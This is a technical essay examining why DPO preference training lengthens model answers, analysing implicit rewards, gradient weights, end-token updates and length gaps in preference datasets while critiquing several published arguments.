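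The origin of the data may explain the difference. For image descriptions, GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses, while an SFT model wrote the rejected ones, either without the image or by continuing part of a chosen answer. GPT-4o's text was probably further from the reference model, so the policy had room to move closer to that text. The rejected text came from a model more like the reference, and for such text the KL argument predicts a falling reward. If so, $m$ has opposite signs within each pair, and extra tokens raise the chosen response's reward but lower the rejected one's.

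The chosen reward can also stay flat during training. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) found this with a length-normalized form of DPO that adds an SFT term to keep the chosen responses probable. The paper attributes the flatness largely to the SFT term but did not test the objective without it.

### A few tokens can decide the sign

An average such as $m = -0.02$ can come from log-ratios that vary widely between tokens. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on UltraFeedback, a set of AI-labelled preference pairs, and looked at the log-ratio of each token. Most lay between −2.5 and +2.5, but the lowest value in a response was typically around −10, which means that the policy had made that token about 22,000 times less likely.

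A single token with a very negative log-ratio can outweigh hundreds of others. If 299 tokens have an average log-ratio of +0.02 and one has −10, the total is about −4 and the mean $m$ is −0.013. Im and colleagues conclude that a significant part of likelihood displacement comes from these outliers. This would also explain how the policy can write better answers while the chosen responses lose probability.

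The outliers are also consistent with the difference between the policy's own answers and those written by others. A token that the policy has made 22,000 times less likely can still appear in a dataset written by people or other models, but the policy itself will almost never produce it, so its own answers avoid the largest negative terms.

The effect of length depends on whether longer responses contain more outliers. If outliers appear at a steady rate, the total falls roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, and a longer chosen response loses more reward. If each response has only one or two, perhaps where its content departs from what the policy would write, the total hardly depends on length, and $m$ shrinks towards zero as the response grows. The distributions that Im and colleagues plotted do not show which case holds.

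### What the policy's own answers add

The KL argument is also relevant to the correlations between reward and length that Park and colleagues measured. They trained Pythia 2.8B on Reddit summaries and on dialogues collected by Anthropic, and found that the correlations were weak or absent on the preference data but strong on the policy's own answers.

Park and colleagues interpret the strong correlation as exploitation outside the training distribution. In classical RLHF, the reward model scores new text from the policy, and the policy can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. DPO generates no new text during training, but the trained policies wrote answers much longer than any typical answer in the data, and on those answers the implicit reward tended to increase with length. Park and colleagues add that a DPO policy is optimal for its implicit reward, so this reward must be driving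 any exploitation.

Any policy is optimal for its own implicit reward by definition. The average implicit reward of a policy's own answers equals beta times the policy's KL divergence from the reference model, so any training that changes the model makes this average positive. A positive average is therefore not evidence of exploitation.

A positive correlation with length is a stronger finding, and its size depends on how far the policy has moved. Suppose training has not changed the distribution of answer lengths, tokens are independent, and the policy diverges from the reference model by $k$ per token. For small changes, the variance of a token log-ratio is about $2k$. If answers have a mean length of $N$ and a variance in length of $V$, then length explains the following share of the variance in reward:

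$$R^2 \approx \frac{k^2 V}{k^2 V + 2kN} = \frac{kV}{kV + 2N}$$

For the policy in the two-word language, $k$ is 0.020. If its texts average 300 words with a standard deviation of 150, length explains about 43% of the variance in reward, although the policy has no preference for length.

The Reddit summaries are much shorter, with the chosen ones averaging 38 tokens and a standard deviation of 14. If the policy's summaries have twice that mean and standard deviation, the same $k$ gives only 9%. Reaching the 30% to 46% that Park and colleagues measured would take a divergence of roughly 0.08 to 0.17 per token, or 6 to 13 over a whole summary. That much divergence is plausible for a policy trained at $\beta = 0.1$, so wording alone could produce the correlation, but the formula doesn't establish that it did.

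Other results from the same experiments suggest that frequency and wording both contributed. The policies' answers were about twice as long as the data, so training must have made long answers more frequent than they were under the reference model, which is a learned preference for length, whatever its origin. If the dataset's answers resembled the reference model's text, differences in wording alone should have produced a negative correlation between implicit reward and length, but Park and colleagues found almost no correlation. Both results could occur if the preference for length roughly cancelled the wording effect on the dataset's answers and added to it on the policy's own. This inference is rough because the dataset's answers were not samples from the reference model.

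Some of the models were trained with a variant of DPO that penalises length explicitly, which kept their answers much closer in length to those of the SFT model. A strong penalty made the correlation between reward and length negative on the dataset's answers. But on the policies' own answers, length still explained at least 30% of the variance in reward. The penalty should have reduced the frequency term, so much of the remaining correlation probably comes from wording.

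Scoring answers from the reference model as well would help to separate the frequency term from the wording term. The frequency term has the same slope for both models' answers, but the wording term's slope changes sign. If the two KL divergences are of similar size, the average of the two fitted slopes estimates the learned preference for length, and half their difference estimates the effect of wording.

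### Reasoning traces and self-selected winners

The totals rose for the 32 solutions that Yang and colleagues scored in *LaSeR*, as the argument about running totals predicts for text the trained model wrote itself. The argument guarantees a rise only on average, but exceptions are unlikely in long responses. If the log-ratio per token has a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the total after 4,000 tokens averages 80 with a standard deviation of only 19.

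Longer solutions tend to finish with a higher summed reward, but this is weaker evidence of a length bias than it seems. The trained model may have shifted towards longer solutions, in which case the frequency term would contribute, or it may simply have kept diverging from the base model at every step. Yang and colleagues later replaced the summed reward with a score from a single token after the end of the solution.

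The wording term could also explain the 1,031-character length gap between winners and losers that Chen and colleagues found when a policy ranked its own answers, even though UltraFeedback had almost no length bias for it to learn. If the two-word policy's texts average 300 words with a standard deviation of 150, and it ranks 16 of them by implicit reward, the top one will be on average roughly 350 words longer than the bottom one. So a gap of this size could arise without any preference for length. Training on the selected pairs could then create that preference, because the longer answer is labelled as the winner in the new dataset.

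### Smaller changes, stronger correlations

The main evidence that wording doesn't explain everything comes from the scaling-law study. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries, using seven values of beta. For each model and checkpoint, they sampled answers to held-out prompts and modelled the summed log-ratio as a constant times the number of tokens. Length explained more of the variance in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the two larger ones. In all three, it explained more when the policy had stayed closer to the reference model.

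They suggest that a policy with limited capacity, or limited freedom to change, relies more on simple features of the data, and length is one of the simplest. On this account, the policy learns a preference for length early, and later training dilutes it with subtler changes.

The correlation with length weakens as the policy moves away from the reference model, which suggests that the frequency term dominates while the two are still close. If wording were the only cause, the formula for $R^2$ implies that the correlation would strengthen instead, because noise would hide the upward trend when the divergence per token is small. The comparison between model sizes is harder to interpret, because the smallest model also reached much higher KL divergences under the same settings.

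Two features of the analysis limit what can be concluded from the pattern. The fitted line, as written, has no constant term, so the quality of the fit depends partly on the average reward and not only on how reward changes with length. The formula also assumes that the policy diverges equally on every prompt. A policy that has diverged a lot may have changed some kinds of answer far more than others, and that extra variation would weaken the correlation at high divergence even if wording were its only source.

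## Whether longer chosen responses get larger training updates

The implicit reward of a trained policy reflects what training has already done. Explaining why DPO-trained models write longer answers also requires looking at the individual updates. Two papers from 2024 argue that these updates are the cause, because a training pair produces a larger update when its chosen response is long.

### The gradient of the DPO loss

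Training changes the model's parameters $\theta$ in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. That direction is the negative of the gradient, the vector of the loss's derivatives with respect to each parameter.

For one pair with margin $\Delta$, the loss is $-\log \sigma(\Delta)$, and its derivative with respect to $\Delta$ is $-\sigma(-\Delta)$. The reference model's log-probabilities in the margin do not depend on $\theta$, so they vanish from the derivative, and the chain rule gives the update direction:

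$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = \beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T_w}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{w,t}\mid x,y_{w,<t}) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T_l}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{l,t}\mid x,y_{l,<t})\right]$$

Each term in the first sum points in the direction that makes one token of the chosen response more likely. The second sum is subtracted, so each of its terms pushes to make one token of the rejected response less likely.

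The factor in front is the pair weight. Its variable part, $\sigma(-\Delta)$, is the Bradley-Terry probability that the rejected response wins, so it measures how wrong the policy still is about the pair. It is 0.5 at a margin of zero and 0.1 at a margin of 2.2.

In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, Roitman gives an example with two explanations of quantum entanglement for a ten-year-old. The chosen explanation has a log-probability of −16.1 under the reference model and −15.3 under the policy. The rejected one has −12.5 and −12.8. At $\beta = 0.1$, the implicit rewards are 0.08 and −0.03, so the margin $\Delta$ is 0.11 and the weight $\sigma(-\Delta)$ is 0.47. The same weight applies to every token of both responses, and the prompt contributes no terms of its own.

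Length can therefore affect an update by changing the margin, and so the weight, or by changing the number of terms in the sums. At the first step of training, every margin is zero and every pair has the same weight, so length can affect the update only through the number of terms.

### Overestimated rewards and the pair weight

In *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, Lu and colleagues argue that DPO overestimates the reward of a long chosen response. This happens only when log-ratios are positive. They also argue that overestimated rewards contribute more to the gradient and underestimated ones less. If both premises hold, the policy would learn from long, plausible answers and neglect short, sound ones.

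The second premise fails for the pair weight even when the first holds. The table shows four made-up pairs at $\beta = 0.1$, in which both responses have the same mean log-ratio $m$. The last two columns give $\sigma(-\Delta)$ times the number of terms, a rough measure of how strongly the update pushes the chosen response up and the rejected response down.

| Chosen / rejected tokens | $m$ | Margin | $\sigma(-\Delta)$ | Upward pushes | Downward pushes |
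|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 / 100 | +0.02 | +0.4 | 0.40 | 120 | 40 |
| 100 / 300 | +0.02 | −0.4 | 0.60 | 60 | 180 |
| 300 / 100 | −0.02 | −0.4 | 0.60 | 180 | 60 |
| 100 / 300 | −0.02 | +0.4 | 0.40 | 40 | 120 |

The argument depends on positive log-ratios, which the first two rows have. The pair with the long chosen response has the overestimated margin and gets the smaller weight. The pair with the short chosen response gets 50% more weight. This is because DPO treats a larger margin as a smaller error and corrects it less.

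Lu and colleagues give the correct weight in their gradient equation, and they thank Shiyue Xu for correcting an unspecified error in that equation in an earlier draft. But in the sentence after the equation, they still describe the margin itself as the weight on the update. If the weight did grow with the margin, their second premise would follow.

They also argue from the sums, and this argument is stronger. A chosen response of 300 tokens contributes 300 upward terms, whatever its reward, and any extra pull from a long chosen response has to come from those terms. But the first two rows contain 400 terms each. Swapping the lengths changes the mix from 300 upward and 100 downward terms to 100 upward and 300 downward, without making the pair as a whole more or less influential.

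Raheja and Pochhi more cautiously write that the gradient encourages verbosity if chosen responses are systematically longer. They state this beside the gradient formula without deriving it. It doesn't obviously follow from the formula, because making a particular long text more likely is different from making long texts more likely in general.

### How much a longer sum adds

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* that earlier researchers argued that long responses receive more gradient updates than concise ones. The paper's method gives some tokens more weight than others, and in its gradient each response contributes its length times a weighted average of its token gradients. With equal weights the method is ordinary DPO, so length multiplies the average token gradient there just as it multiplies the mean log-ratio in the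 reward.

The average also changes with length, though. Token gradients are vectors, and vectors can cancel. For text that the policy itself writes, the expected gradient at each step is exactly zero:

$$\sum_v p(v)\,\nabla_\theta \log p(v) = \nabla_\theta \sum_v p(v) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

When the model samples a response itself, the gradients of different tokens are uncorrelated, so the typical size of their sum grows with the square root of the number of tokens. A 300-token response then contributes about 1.7 times as much as a 100-token one. The gradients for text from a different writer also share a consistent component, which points towards writing more like that writer and can grow in proportion to length. Early in DPO, chosen responses should be fairly close to text the model would sample itself if the developers have just fine-tuned it on them.

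Tokens that the model already predicts well add very little to the training update, so a long stretch of boilerplate adds many terms to the sum without making the update much larger. A language model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each possible next token and converts the logits into probabilities. If a token has probability $p$, the derivative of its log-probability with respect to its own logit is $1 - p$. The derivative is 0.9 for a token with $p = 0.1$ and 0.01 for a token with $p = 0.99$.

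Pairs with large gradients also lose influence sooner. A small step of size $\eta$ on one pair raises that pair's own margin by about $\eta \beta^2 \sigma(-\Delta) \lVert g \rVert^2$, where $g$ is the bracket in the gradient formula, so a long pair's margin tends to grow fast and its weight $\sigma(-\Delta)$ to shrink. At a margin of 3, the weight is about 0.05, down from 0.5 at the start, so 400 terms then count for about as much as 40 did at the start. This matters less if training passes over the data only once, as Roitman advises, because only updates on similar pairs can have raised a pair's margin before it is used.

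Whether long responses get too much influence also depends on whether one wants equal weight per token or per response. The summed reward gives every token in a pair the same coefficient, regardless of response length. Averaging evens out the total per response by giving tokens in longer responses smaller coefficients. *Limite 1B* averages and sets $\beta = 5$, so a token's coefficient before the pair weight is 0.1 in a 50-token response and 0.0025 in a 2,000-token one.

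### Derivatives with respect to probability

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, set out to supply the theoretical explanation that they found missing in the work of Lu and colleagues. Building on an analysis by Feng and colleagues, they treat the DPO loss as a function of two numbers, the policy's probabilities for the chosen and the rejected response, and differentiate with respect to each. The sizes of the two derivatives stand in this ratio:

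$$\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}\right| \Big/ \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right| = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}$$

The formula is correct. When the chosen response is longer, it usually has the lower probability and therefore the larger derivative. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model learns to produce it. When the chosen response is shorter, the rejected response has the larger derivative. They argue that DPO then suppresses the long answer without necessarily making the model prefer the short one. On their account, this imbalance would make the model verbose.

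The size of the ratio is one reason for doubt. If tokens have an average log-probability of −1, a chosen response of 300 tokens and a rejected one of 100 tokens give a ratio of $e^{200}$, or about $10^{87}$. If updates differed by this factor, the rejected response would have no detectable effect on training.

The factor cancels because training doesn't adjust the probabilities of responses directly. It adjusts parameters, and a parameter change moves a probability in proportion to the probability's current size:

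$$\nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The derivative of the loss with respect to the chosen probability is $-\beta\sigma(-\Delta)/\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$. Multiplying it by the gradient of that probability cancels $\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ and leaves $-\beta\sigma(-\Delta)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$. The same cancellation occurs for the rejected response, so both log-probability gradients have coefficients of the same size, the pair weight $\beta\sigma(-\Delta)$.

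If a chosen response has probability 0.001 and a rejected one has probability 0.1, then at $\beta = 0.1$ and a margin of zero, the derivatives of the loss with respect to these probabilities have sizes 50 and 0.5, a ratio of 100. If a parameter change can raise or lower either probability by 1% of its value, the first can change by 0.00001 and the second by 0.001. Multiplying each change by the size of its derivative gives 0.0005 in both cases.

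Liu and colleagues' best reply is in their appendix, which examines each derivative separately instead of the ratio between them. When the chosen probability falls, both derivatives grow. When the rejected probability falls, the chosen response's derivative shrinks and the rejected response's grows. They infer that parameters update faster on data with longer responses, and that this worsens the length problem.

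These are still derivatives with respect to probabilities. After the conversion to parameters, the only part of the pattern that remains is that the pair weight rises when the chosen response becomes less likely and falls when the rejected one does. This holds for one pair during training, with the reference model's probabilities held constant, as the appendix assumes. It doesn't carry over to a comparison between long and short responses, because a longer response has a lower probability under both the policy and the reference model, and the weight depends only on the log-ratios. Before the first update, a pair of 1,000-token answers has exactly the same weight as a pair of 10-token answers.

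Liu and colleagues also plot how the difference in log-probability varies with the lengths of the two responses, using UltraFeedback and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The plot confirms that long responses have low total probabilities, as they do in any language model, but it doesn't measure training updates.

A weaker version of their idea is true. Surprising tokens produce larger gradients through the factor $1 - p$, but this factor depends on how predictable each token is, not on how many tokens came before it.

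Raheja and Pochhi repeat the derivative argument but misstate it. They say that when the chosen response is more probable than the rejected one, the loss has a larger derivative with respect to the rejected response's log-probability than the chosen one's. The derivatives with respect to the log-probabilities always have the same size, $\beta\sigma(-\Delta)$. The inequality holds only for derivatives with respect to the probabilities themselves.

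### One decision to stop, many to continue

Liu and colleagues largely set the rejected response aside, reasoning that lowering its probability may not affect how long the model's answers are. The end token is a reason to think it does. A response of $T$ tokens has $T - 1$ tokens that continue it and one that ends it, and DPO updates the probabilities of all of them. Implementations can differ on whether the end token counts. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) defines a response's token count to include "any scored end-of-turn token".

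Neither of the 2024 papers derives what the updates do to stopping, so the account here is a reading of the gradient formula. Suppose that the policy ends its response with the same probability $h$ at every position, and that a single logit controls this probability. Making an ordinary token more likely pushes the stopping logit down by $h$. Making the end token more likely pushes it up by $1 - h$. (Both figures leave out the pair weight.)

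With $h = 0.01$, the policy's answers average 100 tokens. A chosen response of 300 tokens pushes the stopping logit down by 0.01 at each of the first 299 tokens and up by 0.99 at the last, for a net push of −2. The net push is 0 for a chosen response of 100 tokens and +0.5 for one of 50. In general, it is $1 - hT$ for a chosen response of $T$ tokens and $hT - 1$ for a rejected one. Because each decision to continue pushes the logit so little, these decisions together outweigh the decision to stop only when the response is longer than the policy's average.

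For a whole pair, the net push on stopping is $-h(T_w - T_l)$:

- **The chosen response is longer**, 300 tokens against 100. The push is −2, and the policy becomes less likely to stop.
- **The chosen response is shorter**, 100 tokens against 300. The push is +2, and the policy becomes more likely to stop.

These two pairs cancel at the start of training, when their weights are equal. A dataset moves the stopping probability only if its chosen and rejected responses differ in average length. In the version of UltraFeedback that Huang and colleagues used for one model, chosen responses average 269 tokens and rejected ones 235, so the average pair would push the stopping logit down by 0.34. For a second model, they used answers written by that model and ranked by a reward model. Chosen responses there average 357 tokens and rejected ones 366, which would push the logit up slightly.

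Once training is under way, the pair weights also affect the balance. If long responses have acquired higher rewards, as in the first two rows of the earlier table, the pushes become 0.40 × −2 = −0.8 and 0.60 × 2 = +1.2, for a net of +0.4 in favour of stopping. The weights then counteract a preference for length that the labels don't support, which is the opposite of what Lu and colleagues describe.

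With negative log-ratios, the signs change and the pushes become −1.2 and +0.8, so the balance favours continuing, even though the data contain as many short winners as long ones. As the policy's wording drifts away from the dataset's, long dataset responses lose more total reward than short ones. The preference labels don't justify that difference, and in this simple model training corrects it by making the policy less likely to stop. The correction would end when reward no longer varied with length on the dataset's responses, and by then the policy's own answers would be longer. This fits the contrast that Park and colleagues found between the preference data and the policies' own answers. However, the explanation is inferred from a model with one stopping probability, and nobody has shown that it accounts for much of the growth in length in real training.

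Real models almost never stop in the middle of a sentence and often stop after a concluding one, so the position of each end token matters. A longer chosen response makes the policy more likely to continue past the points where a short answer could have ended, and to stop after a long answer's conclusion. The shorter rejected response makes the policy less likely to stop where that response ends. When the chosen response is the shorter one, the update makes the policy more likely to stop at the end of the short answer, so Liu and colleagues are wrong that DPO merely suppresses the long alternative. But the update also makes the policy less likely to stop at the end of the long rejected answer, so outputs that reach that length may become less likely to end.

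DPO always pushes down the probability of a rejected response's end token, however long the response is. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) gives some evidence that such pushes can lengthen responses. Its experiments used reinforcement learning on Countdown, a number puzzle, where training lowers the probability of the model's wrong answers much as DPO lowers that of rejected ones. Under one way of scaling the rewards, responses lengthened sharply early in training. The same growth occurred in a run with only the negative updates, but not in one with only the positive updates. The paper attributes the growth to negative updates that reduce the probability of all the sampled tokens, especially the end token.

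A downward push on a token is also proportional to $1 - p$, so it gets stronger as the token becomes less likely. If the end token has a probability of 0.8 where an answer should finish, the push is 0.2. At a probability of 0.1, it is 0.9. In DPO, the pair weight limits this growth by shrinking as the margin grows.

Suppressing one token can make answers much longer. *When EOS Tokens Disagree* (2026) describes this in on-policy distillation, a method in which a teacher model scores the tokens that a student model generates. When the teacher used a different end token from the student, training penalised the student's end token even where the teacher would also have stopped. The student's probability for its end token fell from about 0.8 to nearly zero while its responses grew longer.

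The most direct measurement for DPO itself comes from *TD-DPO* (2026), a paper on dialogue for autism intervention. The experiment gave each model a complete reference answer and tracked the probability of the end token as the model continued past it. That probability was consistently lower in the DPO-trained model than in the model after supervised fine-tuning. The paper concludes that DPO tends to weaken the stopping signal. The lower probability could come from the downward push on rejected end tokens or from a preference for length in the data, and the experiment can't separate the two.

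Truncation could add to the problem. Many training programs cut responses at a maximum length, and a chosen response that loses its ending gives the model examples of continuing but no example of stopping.

### The claim that the sum favours short answers

Roitman instead argues that the same sum should favour short answers, for two reasons. The first is that long texts have low log-probability, but the reference model's log-probability offsets this. The second is that standard DPO implicitly penalises verbosity because the model must give high probability to every token of the chosen response.

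DPO's loss doesn't require every token in the chosen response to become more likely. The margin depends on totals across each response's tokens, so a large increase in log-probability on a few tokens can make up for decreases on many others. The chosen response can even become less likely overall, provided that the rejected response's log-probability falls more.

Even if the sum did give long chosen responses too low a score, their training updates would be larger, because the weight in the gradient that Roitman presents earlier in the chapter is largest when the model favours the rejected response. A low score is a disadvantage when finished answers are ranked, but not for a chosen response in training. Lu and colleagues make the opposite mistake by assuming that a high score brings a larger update. Roitman also reports that dividing by length reduces length gaming in benchmarks, which would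 be surprising if the raw sum already discouraged long answers.

The two camps differ because they assume opposite signs for an extra token's contribution. Lu and colleagues assume it adds a positive log-ratio, while Roitman assumes it adds a negative log-probability. Liu and colleagues, like Roitman, start from the low probability of long texts, but they reach the opposite conclusion because they treat low probability as a source of larger derivatives rather than as a low score.

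## What length differences between chosen and rejected responses do

In the simple model of stopping, DPO makes answers longer when chosen responses are longer on average than rejected ones. Most preference datasets have this length difference. It can come from what readers want, a habit of the judges, or the way developers built the pairs, and DPO's loss does not distinguish between these causes.

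### Where the gap comes from

Readers often want fuller answers. A solution that shows its steps is usually more useful than the result alone, and it takes more tokens. When the chosen response is longer for this reason, a model that learns to write more is learning something its users value.

Judges may also reward length that doesn't improve the answer. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of AI answers to clinical cases, found that winning answers were systematically longer than losing ones, but that answers with higher preference scores tended to do worse on safety-critical criteria, whether the case description was short or long.

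Other length differences come from how the pairs are built. When developers pair a large model's responses with a small one's, as they did for Olmo 3, the chosen responses are often longer because large models tend to write more. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes both this effect and a GPT judge's bias toward longer responses.

Length and quality can coincide almost completely. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), a comparison of evaluation methods, researchers generated outputs at three quality levels for 30 tasks. Picking the longer output would have identified the better one in 99.3% of comparisons, while human judges did so in 66.9%. A model trained on those quality labels could do very well by learning length alone. In a follow-up, the researchers reversed which output was longer. They concluded that judges may respond more to which output is longer than to how much longer it is.

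### Why the labels fit several explanations

DPO's loss depends on two responses and which one is labeled as preferred. It doesn't include the reason for the preference, so the model can lower the loss by relying on any feature that predicts the label.

If fuller answers are always longer, a preference for content and a preference for length fit the data equally well. Developers can fix this by adding pairs in which the longer answer doesn't have more content, such as a complete short answer chosen over a padded long one. Biased judges are a harder problem. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi prove in *BA-DPO* (2026) that no number of votes can separate a bias that all judges share from real quality.

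Their argument extends the Bradley-Terry model. Let $\delta(y)$ be 1 for a long response and 0 for a short one, and let judge $k$ add a bonus $\theta_k$ for length. The chance that this judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

$$p_k(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) + \theta_k\,[\delta(y_1) - \delta(y_2)]\big)$$

Adding a constant $c$ to the reward of every long response and subtracting $c$ from every judge's length bonus leaves all these probabilities unchanged. If judges have enough comparisons in common, their votes show how much more one judge favours length than another, but not the average bonus.

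Suppose a short answer is better than a long one by 0.5 points, but every judge gives the long one an extra point for its length. The long answer then wins 62% of the time, the same rate as if it were better by 0.5 points and the judges had no bias. Standard DPO has no term for the judges' length bias, so in both cases it fits a margin of 0.5 in favour of the long answer and trains the same policy.

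Pairs from two fixed models create a similar problem without any judge. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how well a single yes-or-no feature predicts the label. Suppose 80% of the larger model's answers exceed 300 tokens, compared with 40% of the smaller model's. If the two models write independently, only the larger model's answer exceeds 300 tokens in 48% of pairs, and the feature doesn't distinguish the answers in 44%. Guessing at random in those ties gives the right label in 48% + 22% = 70% of pairs. In general the accuracy is

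$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

where $p_c$ and $p_r$ are the shares of chosen and rejected responses with the feature. Adding more prompts of the same kind doesn't reduce this accuracy, because every new pair comes from the same two models.

### How large the gaps are

In the datasets behind the early evidence of verbosity, chosen and rejected responses differ little in length. Park and colleagues measured the difference in both the Anthropic dialogues and the Reddit summaries they trained on. The other rows of the table come from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025), which reports token counts for its own strong-weak pairs and for the preference data of Tülu 3, an open model.

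| Preference data | Mean chosen length | Mean rejected length | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic dialogues | 79.6 | 75.7 | +3.9 |
| Reddit summaries | 37.9 | 35.2 | +2.7 |
| Tülu 3 | 443.9 | 441.3 | +2.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 709.1 | 776.5 | −67.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 779.3 | 1,041.3 | −262.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 776.5 | 1,317.8 | −541.3 |

In the dialogues, the gap between the mean chosen and rejected lengths is about 5% of the rejected mean and is tiny compared with the standard deviation of about 74 tokens. The medians, 57 and 51 tokens, are slightly further apart than the means. In the summaries, the gap is about a fifth of a standard deviation. If the lengths within a pair were independent and normally distributed, always picking the longer summary would identify the chosen one about 56% of the time.

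The last three rows seem to contradict the rule that larger models write more. Geng and colleagues suspect that the small models sometimes repeat themselves until they reach the maximum length. A few such answers can make the mean gap negative even when the chosen response is usually longer. For example, if the chosen response is 100 tokens longer in nine pairs and 2,000 tokens shorter in a tenth, the mean gap is −110 tokens.

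The share of pairs in which the chosen response is longer determines how well length predicts the label. The average length gap determines the net push toward or away from stopping in the simple model. Tokens in long repetitions probably have less effect than other tokens because they are easy to predict.

Individual pairs can also differ greatly in length even when the average difference is near zero, and many pairs in recent synthetic data do. In the Olmo 3 data before filtering, the chosen response was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one in a fifth of the pairs labelled by a GPT judge, and at least 564 tokens longer in a fifth of the strong-weak pairs.

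### Strong-weak pairs with and without a length gap

Geng and colleagues proposed strong-weak pairs as a cheap substitute for judged data. Curci and colleagues tested the idea on a preference dataset made for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. The dataset's responses came from many models, and an AI judge had labelled them. Curci and colleagues kept the prompts, generated new responses with one larger and one smaller model, and always labelled the larger model's response as chosen. They discarded truncated responses, which would have distorted the lengths.

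For each dataset, the table shows the length gap and the percentage-point change in benchmark scores after training. The fourth column shows the average published gain of four models from the Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families over seven benchmarks. The last column shows the gain on four benchmarks for the OLMo 2 model that the prompts were designed for.

| Source of responses | Chosen is longer | Median gap in characters | Mean gain, four models | Gain, OLMo 2 1B |
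|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many models and a judge | 55% | 64 | +2.5 | +4.8 |
| Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | 82% | 510 | 0.0 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 81% | 524 | +0.1 | +0.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B over 9B | 87% | 723 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B over 1B | 48% | 0 | +0.5 | −0.9 |
| OLMo 2 32B over 1B | 44% | −8 | +1.0 | −0.4 |

The judged data did best by a wide margin. A length gap can't fully explain why the other data did worse, because the OLMo 2 pairs have almost no gap and still did poorly. The size of the gap doesn't predict the ranking either. Across the four models, the Gemma 2 pairs had the largest gap but did as well as the OLMo 2 7B pairs. For the OLMo 2 model itself, both Qwen3 datasets beat both OLMo 2 datasets.

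Curci and colleagues looked for other shortcuts in the formatting. They trained a simple classifier to tell chosen from rejected answers to school maths problems, using eleven features such as bold text and numbered lists, but not length. For a pair of OLMo 2 models, the classifier reached an AUROC of 83%, where 50% is chance. For a second pair, it separated the answers perfectly. During DPO, the policies ranked the chosen response first about 27 percentage points more often on strong-weak pairs than on the judged data, yet their benchmark scores improved less. This would be expected if the policies had learned to recognise the larger model's style.

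When the responses came from nine models instead of two, still without a judge, the average gain rose for three of the four trained models but remained below the gain from judged data. This supports the explanation indirectly. Curci and colleagues thought removing the stylistic shortcuts one by one was impractical, so they didn't test whether any particular feature caused the loss.

These results show that length is one shortcut among several, but they don't test the summed reward because all the runs used a length-normalized loss. The paper also doesn't report how long the trained models' answers were.

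### Splitting UltraFeedback by length

Lu and colleagues tested the summed reward on data with opposite length gaps. From the 61,000 pairs in UltraFeedback, they took two subsets of 27,000 pairs each. The chosen response was always longer than the rejected one in the first subset and always shorter in the second. They trained Tulu2-13B-SFT on each subset and on the full dataset, and repeated all three runs with a length-balanced reward, which compares equal numbers of tokens from the two responses.

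The table gives average scores on five benchmarks and separate scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions such as a minimum word count.

| Training data | Average, DPO | Average, balanced | IFEval, DPO | IFEval, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.97 | 52.81 | 43.76 | 44.12 |
| Chosen always longer | 50.99 | 50.75 | 37.89 | 38.01 |
| Chosen always shorter | 40.59 | 49.73 | 6.00 | 33.93 |

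Before preference training, the model averaged 49.69 and scored 37.17 on IFEval. Standard DPO on the short-chosen pairs lowered its average by nine points, and about two-thirds of that drop came from IFEval. The balanced reward prevented the drop, but it only returned the average to its starting point, and IFEval stayed about three points below its starting score.

The experiment's strongest evidence is that the effect of the loss depended on the data. Switching to the balanced reward raised the average by 9.1 points on the short-chosen subset and lowered it by 0.2 on the long-chosen one. The smaller differences mean little. Elsewhere in the paper, DPO on UltraFeedback averages 52.80, almost the same as the balanced reward's 52.81 in this experiment.

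Length still distinguishes chosen from rejected responses in the short-chosen subset. The chosen response is shorter in every pair, so a policy can fit all 27,000 labels by learning to be brief. Lu and colleagues argue instead that the subset removes length as a distinguishing feature, so the model should learn from content, but DPO underestimates the reward and training collapses.

The model's behaviour changed drastically, which fits the high weight that DPO gives to low-margin pairs. Lu and colleagues argue that underestimated rewards produce weak updates, but weak updates would have left the model near its starting score of 49.69.

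Very short answers could explain the scores. Apart from IFEval, the largest fall was 6.1 points on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems on which models do better when they write out their reasoning. Scores fell by 0.7 to 4.3 points on the other three benchmarks, which are multiple-choice tests where answer length matters less. A model that had learned to write too much might lose little on any of these tests, so the contrast between the subsets may be partly because short answers lower these scores more than long ones do. The answer lengths from each run would settle the question, but Lu and colleagues don't report them.

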